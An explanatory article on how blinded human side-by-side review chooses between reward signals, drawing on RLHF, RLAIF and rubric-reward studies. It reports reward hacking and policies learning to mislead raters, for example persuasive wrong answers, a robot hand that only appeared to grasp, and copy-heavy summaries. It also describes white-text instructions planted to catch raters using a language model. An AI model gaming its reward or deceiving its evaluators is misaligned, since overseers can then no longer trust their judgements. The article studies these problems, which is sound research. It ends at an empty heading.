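# Human side-by-side review as the judge between reward signals, and how it can be misled

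## How a side-by-side review decides between two rewards

Side-by-side review is a way to choose between two versions of a language model. A rater, who may be a crowd worker, an expert or an ordinary user, sees each version's output for the same prompt without knowing which version wrote which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Developers use the method to choose between two reward signals, among other things.

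A reward signal is the number that training pushes up. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and changes so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. The reward can come from almost anything that yields a number, such as whether a program passes its tests, how many items on a written list of criteria an output satisfies (a rubric reward), or the score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Training on a reward derived from human judgement is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer choosing between two rewards needs to know which yields the better policy, and often decides by showing people what the two policies write.

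### From one model to two policies

The developer trains two copies of the same model, one on each reward, and keeps everything else as equal as possible. If the starting models were different, one might win because it started out better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with a model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model drifted from that starting point.

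Both policies then answer the same held-out prompts, which neither saw in training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reused the same 400 held-out prompts for its comparisons on one dataset, with no random variation in the wording of the answers and a single limit on their length.

Next the developer hides where each output came from. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three annotators compared pairs under the neutral labels A and B. The researchers assigned the labels at random and hid the policies' identities and the reward values. The annotators watched recorded runs of an agent's behaviour rather than reading text, but the procedure is the same. Random order also guards against favouring whichever output comes first. *Features as Rewards* (2026) shuffled its pairs for that reason, while *Inverse RL Helps Align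 AI by Imitating Humans* showed its judge every pair in both orders. The judge in those two studies was a language model. Showing each pair to people twice doubles their reading, so shuffling takes less work. Shuffling doesn't hide style, however, and a policy that has learned to write at greater length remains recognisable by its length.

The last step is to count the judgments. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, three annotators judged policies whose rewards were learned in different ways. In one setting, adding "reason supervision" to the formula for learning the reward raised the average preference score from 33.1% to 65.4%. The standard deviation across annotators was about 7 points, much smaller than the 32-point gain.

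Reviewers need not compare the two policies' outputs directly. Stiennon and colleagues scored each policy by how often people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset. A developer can rank any number of policies this way, but has to assume that the policy with the higher score would also win a direct comparison, which may not hold.

### Why the rewards cannot settle it themselves

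If both policies are scored with both rewards, each will probably come out ahead on the reward it was trained on, so this test is unlikely to settle which reward is better, though it would cost less than human review. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that optimising against a fixed learned reward almost always raises the score on that reward, whether or not the quality people care about improves. A high score on the reward used in training therefore shows that the training worked, but is poor evidence that the reward was worth training on.

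The sizes of the scores don't help either. A reward model learns from pairs of outputs, and its training formula contains only the difference between their scores, so adding 100 to every score would not affect training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to recentre their reward models before comparing them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the conflict a formal statement. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under the first reward, and J₂(π) for the same under the second. The two rewards are "hackable" relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

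J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The first reward gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and nothing for the bedroom or kitchen, while the second gives 1 point for each room. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 under either reward. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 under the first and 2 under the second, so the two rewards rank the robots differently. The definition still holds if the two rewards are swapped, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which reward is at fault. Readers can tell because they know the owner wants the whole house clean, and raters bring that kind of outside knowledge to a review.

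Conflicts of this sort are hard to rule out in advance. Skalse and colleagues prove that across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards can avoid conflict only if one of them is constant. For a finite set of policies, such as the two a developer has just trained, the rewards may agree, but both could still score the worse policy higher.

Scoring both policies with a third automatic measure, which neither trained on, removes the advantage each has on its own reward. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generation, trained with a reward computed by text-recognition software and tested with several evaluators held out of training. But held-out evaluators are also imperfect measures of what people want. The study also included a small human comparison, in which one of the paper's authors made a single judgement for each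 of 30 prompts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements for any policy trained on a reward model, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing better at the task the reward was meant to measure. Formal definitions differ on how bad the outcome must be. Skalse and colleagues require only that the stand-in reward and the true reward disagree on some pair of policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires more than a disagreement. The stand-in must first track the true reward under some ordinary reference policy, and the policy that maximises the stand-in must then earn less true reward than that reference policy. In its traffic example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block the motorway on-ramps. The average rises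 because traffic already on the motorway flows freely, but the cars on the ramps stand still and the overall result is worse than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the *Correlated Proxies* definition and describes it as the less strict of the two.

Over-optimisation happens when training pushes so hard on an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Measuring it with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised policies against the small models while tracking the large model's score. They call the large model "gold", but it only stands in for human preferences. A gold label, in the other sense of the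 term, is a trusted record of whether an output is correct, fixed independently of the raters, and the large model doesn't provide that.

The large model's score first rose and then fell. For the simplest method, which draws n outputs and keeps the one the small model scores highest, the curve followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions) and α and β depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero by d = α/β. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same shape with real raters. Light optimisation against an early version of their reward model improved the summaries, heavier optimisation made them worse, and in the end the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference.

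Which of two rewards raters prefer can therefore depend on how much training the policies have had. For example, two invented rewards might follow the formula, the first with α = 1 and β = 0.1 and the second with α = 0.8 and β = 0.05. At d = 3, the first yields a quality of 2.1 and the second 1.95. At d = 8, the first falls to 1.6 and the second rises to 3.2. Raters would choose the first reward if they saw the policies early and the second if they saw them late, without having judged badly in either case.

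### The true objective, the judge and the reward

Raters' verdicts only approximate quality, although the discussion so far has treated the two as the same. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. The true objective is what the developer wants from the policy, for instance a correct answer. Experts without a time limit can usually establish it, but they are too expensive to use at scale. Human judgement is the verdict that individual people give in practice, often taking shortcuts because they are in a hurry. The training reward is an automatic imitation of human judgement that can be computed for every output during training.

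Gao and colleagues use a synthetic experiment to study the gap between the training reward and the judgements it imitates. They say the main thing their setup leaves out is the gap between those judgements and what people really want. Raters may choose an option that only appears to match their intent. As an example, Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

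A flaw in the training reward does little harm to a side-by-side review if the human raters don't share it. Wen and colleagues mention a summariser that scored well on word overlap with reference summaries but wrote barely readable text, which any rater can see. A flaw that the raters do share can mislead the review. Suppose people tend to believe an answer that argues with confidence, right or wrong. A reward model that learns from their choices will score confident argument highly, and training will produce more of it. When the developer then asks people to compare the new policy with its rival, they may favour the new one for its confidence. This can happen even if none of them supplied training labels, as long as they have the same tendency as the people who did.

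This argument describes what could happen, and Wen and colleagues point out a reason it might not. The policy is trained directly on the reward, not on the later raters' verdicts, so a trick that works on the reward model may not work on people. They tested whether such tricks carry over to people, using reading questions and programming problems.

The argument applies most strongly when the two rewards have different origins. If one comes from human preferences and the other from, say, a set of software tests, only the first reflects the raters' weaknesses. The review is then biased towards the first reward, and blinding does not correct this.

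### What approval can hide

The effect is easy to put in numbers. Human approval is the share of outputs that raters judge correct or good. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accept as correct, and computing it takes gold labels. Approval then has two parts:

approval = (share correct × acceptance of correct outputs) + (share wrong × false positive rate).

Suppose half of a policy's outputs are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Approval is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%. If training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters accept 60% of them, and changes nothing else, approval rises to 70% even though still only half of the outputs are correct.

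A real improvement could have produced the same figure. If raters still approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, approval reaches 70% when correctness rises from 50% to 75%.

| Policy (invented numbers) | Correct | False positive rate | Approval | Raters' verdicts that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong answers more persuasive | 50% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
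| More answers correct | 75% | 40% | 70% | 25% |

Someone who sees only the approval column cannot tell the second row from the third. With gold labels they can, because the raters' mistakes go up in one case and down in the other.

### Win rates and ties

The main result of a side-by-side review is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one policy's output. *GOPO* (2026), which compares two trained policies with a model as judge, defines it as the share of prompts on which one policy wins overall. Without ties, a win rate of 50% means no overall preference. In *Features as Rewards*, the trained policy won 508 comparisons and the original model won 491, which the researchers took as a sign that training had not damaged general answer quality.

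The win rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human raters compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the model it started from. By majority verdict, the trained policy won 50.7% of comparisons and lost 8.7%, which leaves about 40.6% tied. Its win rate is 50.7% if ties stay in the total but count for neither policy, 71% if each tie counts as half a win, and 85% if ties are dropped.

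Whether ties are counted can even reverse a comparison between judges. A majority of four language models, judging the same two policies, gave 63.3% wins, 23.3% ties and 13.3% losses. The trained policy's win rate is higher with the models than with the human raters when ties are counted (63% to 51%), but slightly lower when they are dropped (83% to 85%). The raters were non-experts, and the study was small and presented as a diagnostic check. Some protocols also create ties that no judge declared. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* forced a choice in each presentation order, counted contradictory answers as ties and then removed them from the total.

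### Agreement between raters

Two raters who see the same pair will not always choose alike. Inter-rater agreement is how often they do, and the raw figure flatters them, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that could be achieved. A ratio of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*). With more than two raters, analysts most often average over all pairs.

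If raters agree on 80% of items and the two possible verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If raters can also call a tie and all three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement falls to one third, and the same 80% gives a kappa of 0.7.

Kappa is harder to interpret when raters strongly favor one policy. Suppose each of two raters prefers the same policy on 90% of pairs, and they agree on 80% of pairs. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% agreement, so kappa is about −0.11. If the analyst instead records the same choices as "left" or "right", which shuffling has made equally common, kappa is 0.6. A low kappa can therefore come from careless raters or from one policy being much better than the other. A high kappa shows only that the raters agree with each other, and they can both be wrong.

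### Choosing the better output and judging one output right

A side-by-side preference records which of two outputs a rater thinks is better, not whether either is correct. When both are wrong, a rater who must choose still picks a winner, and that win counts as much as any other. If raters instead judge each output as right or wrong, researchers can calculate an approval rate and check the verdicts against gold labels to get a false positive rate.

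Studies often combine pairwise choices with judgments of single outputs. Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected pairwise choices but used ratings of single summaries on a seven-point scale when the policies' summaries differed so much in length that direct comparison was difficult. Wen and colleagues asked their raters whether one output was correct, although one of the rewards they trained on came from pairwise votes.

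Converting approval rates into side-by-side win rates requires an assumption about how raters behave. The simplest is that a rater prefers the output they would have accepted on its own, and calls a tie when they would have accepted both or neither. If the two acceptances are also independent, the more persuasive of the invented policies, with 70% approval, wins 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of comparisons against the one with 60%, loses 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% and ties the rest. With ties dropped, its win rate is 61%, even though the two policies are correct equally often.

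Real raters may do better than this, because when they see two answers that contradict each other, they know at least one is wrong, which they couldn't learn from seeing a single answer. They may also do worse, if seeing two outputs at once makes them pay more attention to polish and length. Evidence from single-output judgements therefore applies only indirectly to the choice between rewards.

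## Comparing rewards for summaries: word overlap, human feedback and AI feedback

Researchers developed much of this method for summarisation, in studies published between 2019 and 2023. The models of those years were small and weak by today's standards, so their scores are out of date, but the difficulties with raters remain. Summaries suit human review because a patient rater can check each statement against the source text.

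Before then, researchers who trained summarisers by reinforcement learning often used a formula as the reward, typically ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE requires very little computation, but it measures wording rather than meaning. If the reference is "my landlord hasn't repaired my fridge", the summary "my landlord has repaired my fridge" shares five of its six words but is wrong about whether the fridge was repaired.

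### Quick labels and copied sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a version of the language model GPT-2 using a reward model based on human choices. Raters recruited through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, saw four outputs for each prompt and picked the best.

One of their experiments directly compared two rewards for training policies to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy mood. One policy was trained on a reward model built from 5,000 human choices, and the other on the score of a classifier that had learned to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. Three raters judged each of 1,024 passages, and the majority preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of them. The test gave that policy an advantage because the raters came from the same company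 as the people who had supplied the training choices, but a happy passage is at least easy to recognise.

Summaries were harder to judge. The researchers collected up to 60,000 human choices on each of two datasets, one of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and one of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Raters preferred the policy trained on these choices to an "imitation" policy, trained only to reproduce human-written summaries, on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. They also preferred it to the human-written summaries, on 96% and 84%. But it lost to a trivial method that copies the first three sentences of the source, winning only 45% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 40% on news articles.

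The policy had also mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It chose which sentences to copy, though, and usually skipped openings such as "hello".

Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters took a shortcut by mainly checking for copying. Their instructions told raters to mark down invented information and didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always true and quick to spot, so raters could work fast by checking for copying without weighing what the summary left out. The reward model then learned to score copying highly. This was hard to catch because raters labelled outputs during training, and by the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's choices might already have gone into the reward model. When two of the authors later answered a sample of the raters'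 Reddit questions, they picked the same summary as each other 61% of the time, but matched a Scale rater's pick only 38% of the time. Random picks among four summaries would agree 25% of the time.

In a small accuracy check, the authors read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supports. The copying policy passed on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, and the imitation policy on 8 and 19. The raters had therefore picked the more accurate policy, and this check alone would have made the copying policy look even better. Comparing the summaries with the first three sentences and counting copied sentences revealed the copying. Without these checks, a 97% win rate would have looked like a large advance in summarising. Contrary to the raters' preference, ROUGE scores were slightly lower for the copying policy than for the imitation policy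 on both datasets, but on news they were higher for the first three sentences than for either policy.

### Closer supervision of the raters

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, many of them from the same team, set out to improve the quality of the ratings. They sent raters large batches of comparisons instead of collecting choices during training. They recruited through the freelance platform Upwork and the labelling services Scale and Lionbridge, gave each recruit paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. They paid by the hour, so raters earned nothing extra by rushing. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey, just under half were American, about a third were Filipino, and most had a university degree.

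Before comparing two summaries, the rater read them without seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a rater who already knew the post might have missed. The rater then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale that also recorded confidence. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters. The researchers also answered some questions themselves, discussed disagreements by chat and video call, and dismissed the weakest raters. Most batches repeated the same comparison between imitation summaries and human-written ones to detect drift in the raters' standards, and the result stayed roughly constant.

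Raters and researchers now agreed on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Raters in 2020 chose between two summaries and in 2019 between four, so the raw percentages can't be set side by side, but correcting for chance makes them roughly comparable:

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019, four options | Kappa | 2020, two options | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with researcher | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
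| Researcher with rater | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |

The kappas are calculated as if each option were equally likely to win. Researchers disagreed with each other about as much as before, so judging summaries had become no easier. But the raters now applied the researchers' standard, which they had not done in 2019.

Agreement also depended on how different the two summaries were. Researchers agreed on about 80% of pairs that set an imitation summary against a human-written one, but on only about 65% of pairs drawn from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. Summaries from two policies trained on different rewards may be almost as similar to each other, so a developer should expect low agreement exactly when the choice is difficult. Taking the most common verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on the training data.

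Under the new procedure, simple copying scored poorly on Reddit posts, unlike in 2019, though the researchers had also removed many weak human-written summaries from the dataset. On news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. The researchers examined 143 of these cases and found 20 in which raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable, so some of the 2019 raters' dislike of human-written news summaries may also have been sound judgement.

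### Preferences and accuracy in the 2020 study

The study compared models trained only on general text, imitation policies, and policies trained on the learned reward. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on the learned reward to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation policy ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on the learned reward did better still, but part of its lead came from writing longer summaries. Controlling for length with a regression lowered its score by about 5 points, to around 65%.

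No independent record of errors supported these figures. Raters from the same pool scored accuracy on a seven-point scale, and the instructions capped the score at 5 for any summary that included a claim that was not in the post. The policies trained on the learned reward scored higher than the imitation policies on accuracy, coherence and coverage, most clearly on coverage.

A separate accuracy score is useful because raters can prefer the less accurate summary. In an example the researchers picked to show this, a bride wrote that dress shopping made her anxious. One summary claimed that she was unsure whether to try dresses on, which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but left out most of what worried her. Four raters preferred the first summary and three preferred the second.

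### ROUGE against the learned reward

Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE directly with three learned reward models. For each post, they drew N summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter imitation policy, with N up to 2,048, and kept the one that scored highest on the reward being tested. People then judged the summaries each reward selected. The procedure uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that ROUGE and the reward models use different scales.

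A larger N means stronger optimisation. The selected summaries stand at a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy of

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048. By comparison, the study's final policies, trained by reinforcement learning, stood at 14 and 18. The two kinds of optimisation don't match exactly on this measure, because reinforcement learning moved the policy further for the same gain in reward.

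Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped improving them sooner than selecting by any of the reward models, and at a much lower level of quality. Further selection by ROUGE also appeared to make summaries worse much faster. ROUGE did this badly even though it is computed using the human-written summary of the same post, which the reward model isn't given.

How often each reward agreed with raters helps explain the result. On pairs of the weaker summaries, from imitation policies, ROUGE's word-overlap measure gave a higher score to the one raters preferred about 57% of the time. On pairs of the better summaries, from the policy trained on the learned reward, that fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The larger reward model agreed with raters on 62% of these better pairs, about as often as two raters agreed with each other.

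However, the judges came from the same pool of raters whose judgments had been used to train the reward models, which may have favoured the learned reward. The researchers' own choices provide a partial check. On pairs from the smaller imitation policy, they matched the larger reward model 78% of the time and ROUGE 59%. But the researchers had trained the raters, so this shows only that the result didn't depend on habits the raters had picked up by themselves.

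The learned reward also broke down under enough optimisation, as the over-optimisation curve with real raters showed. The researchers printed summaries from a policy at a divergence of about 250, far higher than for the final policies. One begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", and others follow the same pattern whatever the post was about, which any rater would notice.

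Raters are less likely to notice a reward model's preference for length, because they may share it. When raters compared summaries with versions edited to improve them, they chose the edited version 89% of the time if it was longer and 76% if it was shorter. The gap was wider for the larger reward model, at 89% and 66%. Longer edits may have been better on average, which could explain the raters' gap.

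### AI feedback against human feedback

Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested whether a language model could make the choices instead, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model picks the better of two outputs, and a reward model learns from its picks. For summaries, the human feedback came from the choices that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The policies trained with human and AI feedback both started from the same imitation policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, while a large version supplied the AI choices.

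The large model matched human choices on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73–77% agreement among people in the 2020 study, but the comparison favors the model because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident.

Three raters then ranked the policies' outputs for each prompt, with no ties allowed. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.6 and 0.7. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical, but three people ranking at random would average about 0.33. The reported values correspond to a moderate average correlation, 0.40 to 0.55, between two raters' rankings.

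| Comparison, judged by people | Win rate of the first | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback against imitation | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback against imitation | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback against imitation | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback against imitation | 64% | 61% |
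| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback against human feedback | 52% | 50% |

Neither direct comparison gave a win rate significantly different from 50%. For summaries, length accounts for more than half of each policy's margin above 50% against the imitation policy. Adjusting for length lowers the AI-feedback policy's win rate from 71% to 59%. Its summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the imitation policy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the regression used for this adjustment may not fully capture the effect of length.

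For a third task, harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately. They rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the imitation policy. These ratings separate the two rewards only on harmlessness, and a policy that politely declined every request could score close to 100%.

The study also shows why developers use human review: choosing a policy by its reward model's accuracy can mean choosing the one raters like less. The reward model trained on human choices predicted other human choices better than the one trained on AI choices (79% against 74% on summaries), yet the two resulting policies tied in human review. In another comparison, Lee and colleagues trained two policies on AI choices, changing only the prompt given to the labelling model. The short prompt produced the more accurate reward model (78%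 against 74%), but raters preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

### What the tie left out

A 50% win rate can mean that two policies write nearly the same thing, or that each is better in a different way. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and found that many were similar, but that the policies sometimes made different mistakes. The human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as giving the writer's age as 20 when the post didn't include it. The AI-feedback policy was sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences and stray endings such as "How do I get over this?" when the writer hadn't asked anything like that.

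To see whether the pattern was general, Lee and colleagues asked raters to rank the two policies' summaries blind on accuracy, coverage and coherence, using 70 examples. The difference was not significant. This is weak evidence of equality, because a win rate from 70 comparisons has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. Apart from the researchers' own reading, it was also the study's only check on factual accuracy. Without those two checks, the tie in overall preference would have given no reason to suspect that one reward might produce more invention and the other clumsier prose. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, so a developer would probably choose on price and accept whatever difference in accuracy came with it.

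Both trained policies often ended their summaries with extra full stops or spaces. Lee and colleagues thought this might be reward hacking and removed the extra characters before the raters saw the summaries. This kept the raters' attention on the content, but it also meant that they judged slightly different summaries from those a developer would release without the same clean-up.

### Contests since 2023

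People have compared rival rewards more recently, as in the 2026 study of reason-guided reward modelling, but they judged recordings of an agent rather than text. Human raters have also judged policies trained on rubric rewards. It is less clear whether anyone in 2025 or 2026 repeated the 2020 and 2023 comparisons on text, with people judging between rewards based on word overlap, human feedback or AI feedback.

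*BLEUBERI* (2025) used word overlap as a reward, measured with BLEU, a score from machine translation that is similar to ROUGE. On creative tasks, policies trained on BLEU scored 66.7, policies trained on a reward model scored 67.2, and policies trained by imitation scored 60.4. If human raters confirmed such a result, it would qualify the 2020 finding against word overlap. The quality of the references may matter, since BLEU also worked well with references written by a model, while ROUGE in 2020 relied on summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts.

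*PrivacyAlign* (2026) builds two rewards from the same human annotations and trains with the same algorithm on each. One scores a new output using the annotations for that prompt, and the other is a reward model trained on annotations from the whole training set. This isolates the form of the reward more cleanly than the 2023 study, where the source of the labels also changed. The blinded human comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* compared a trained policy with its own starting point, so it tested whether training helped, not which reward was better.

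AI feedback is now used for more than preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same kind of model judge being used for evaluation and rubric rewards. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still cites the 2023 study for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. It also identifies how the AI judge's biases affect the trained policy as a key question.

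## Rubric rewards judged by experts and by small panels

Many tasks have no test that a program can run, and paying people to compare thousands of outputs during training costs too much. A rubric reward avoids both problems by having a language model check each output against a written list of criteria. These checks don't establish whether people who know the subject would prefer what the policy learns to write. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked 25 machine learning experts to judge this.

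Their policy, the open-weight model Qwen-3-30B, learned to write research plans. It received a research goal, such as finding an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before using a software tool, and had to propose a method in at most 750 words. Carrying out a plan would be the best test of it, but nobody can do that for every plan written during training, so the reward had to come from the plan's text alone.

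### A reward built from published papers

One language model read several thousand published papers and drafted up to three research goals from each. It gave every goal 15 criteria and a summary of how the paper had solved the problem. A second model cut each goal's criteria to ten and kept the best goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals from papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. For the documentation goal, one criterion requires the method to run without manual work, which is stated in the goal. Another requires a rule for when to stop revising the documentation, which the policy has to think of without being told.

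The policy sees only the goal. The grader, a frozen copy of the same model from before training, also sees the ten criteria and the summary of the paper's solution. Checking a plan with that information is easier than writing one without it, so a model can usefully grade plans from a later version of itself. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses, because models of this size are otherwise too lenient. It then finds the part of the plan that deals with each criterion and lists which of seven general guidelines that part violates. The part must cover the whole criterion, be specific, contain no overlooked flaw, justify its choices, avoid needless cost and effort, raise no ethical problem and fit the rest of the plan. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the list of violations is empty. The reward is

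reward = (criteria satisfied / 10) − penalty,

where the penalty is 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or lacks the markers that should enclose it, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven criteria earns 0.7 within the limit and −0.3 beyond it. Early experiments without a limit produced much longer plans, since a longer plan touches on more criteria and language-model graders tend to favour length. The policy writes eight plans for each goal, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

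### The experts' task

The experts ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners. For 100 goals, they compared the trained policy's plans with those of the same model before training. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each judgement, which makes 300 judgements and 225 hours.

Experts scored each plan from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to an average graduate student carrying it out. They also chose the better plan on five narrower questions. They saw the rubric's ten criteria only after answering, and were instructed not to change their answers. If they had seen the rubric first, they might have scored the plans by it, and the study would have tested little more than whether the policy had learned the rubric.

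In a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using a language model to do the work. In response, they hid sentences in the instructions in white text, which a person would not notice but a model would read if given the document. One was an instruction for any language model to prefer plan A to plan B, and another was an instruction to include a particular phrase in the written justification. Raters who have to read long technical documents have a strong reason to give the work to a language model, and a panel that did so would be reporting the model's preferences.

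| Question | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall figure has a 95% confidence interval of ±5.3 percentage points. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89. On the experts' scale, 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes, and 6 means a useful plan that is sometimes vague or mistaken.

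All three experts agreed on 33 of the 100 goals, and they preferred the trained policy on 31 of those. We should expect a split more lopsided than the 70% when we count only unanimous verdicts. If three people each tossed a coin that favoured the trained policy 70% of the time, they would all agree on 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of goals, and the trained policy would win about 34 of every 37.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of agreement between experts. All three pairs of experts agreed when the verdict was unanimous, and one of the three agreed when it split two to one, so average agreement between two experts was 33% + 67%/3, or 55%. Chance would give 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, so kappa is about −0.06. This assumes every expert preferred one of the two plans. Experts could also score the plans equally, and a tie breaks unanimity, so true agreement was probably higher, though still low. The panel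 as a whole clearly preferred the trained policy, but three experts' opinions on one goal were a poor guide to which plan was better for that goal.

### Better on requirements, worse on feasibility

Annotators said the trained policy's plans often included more rigorous tests for things not stated in the goal. The untrained model's plans were simpler, but were often vague or violated a stated constraint. The added rigour made the trained policy's plans more complicated, which explains their low feasibility score. Their clarity score is closer to 50% and may reflect only a slight disadvantage.

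The reward included a sound guideline against needless cost and effort, which in principle should have discouraged this. Goel and colleagues trace the failure to the grader, which could not recognise wasteful plans. As training went on, the grader's marks for the plans' efficiency rose, while those from a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, fell.

A developer who asked only for an overall preference would have seen 70% and missed the problem. Goel and colleagues point out that scientists can filter out the unnecessary steps. An experienced scientist probably can, but the overall question was about an average graduate student, who may not know which steps to drop.

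### Stopping before the reward went wrong

The human study was expensive, so Goel and colleagues ran it only once, at the end. To choose which version of the policy the experts would see, they had Claude-4-Sonnet grade plans for a separate set of goals during training, using the same kind of rubric. The training grader's scores kept rising. Claude's scores rose too at first, but began to diverge at about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. This is the over-optimisation pattern that Gao and colleagues measured, with a stronger grader standing in for people. Goel and colleagues chose the policy from step 100.

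Without the second grader, the researchers could have spent 225 hours of expert time on a policy that was past its best. However, no expert compared the step-100 policy with a later one, so the evidence that quality stopped improving comes from Claude alone. Claude's verdicts matched the experts' poorly. When it compared the plans from the human study, it agreed with the experts' majority on 50% of goals (kappa 0.08). When it judged whether a plan satisfied a single criterion, it agreed with them 44% to 46% of the time (kappas 0.13 and 0.16).

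A grader this noisy can still show when a policy stops improving, because random errors average out over many plans. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias. If Claude penalized detail more than the experts did, its scores would have started falling too early, and the policy the experts would have rated best might have come after step 100.

The method also needs a grader stronger than the policy. A developer training the world's most capable model has no such grader, and Goel and colleagues accept that the developer would need human experts for these intermediate checks as well.

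### What a kappa of 0.297 means

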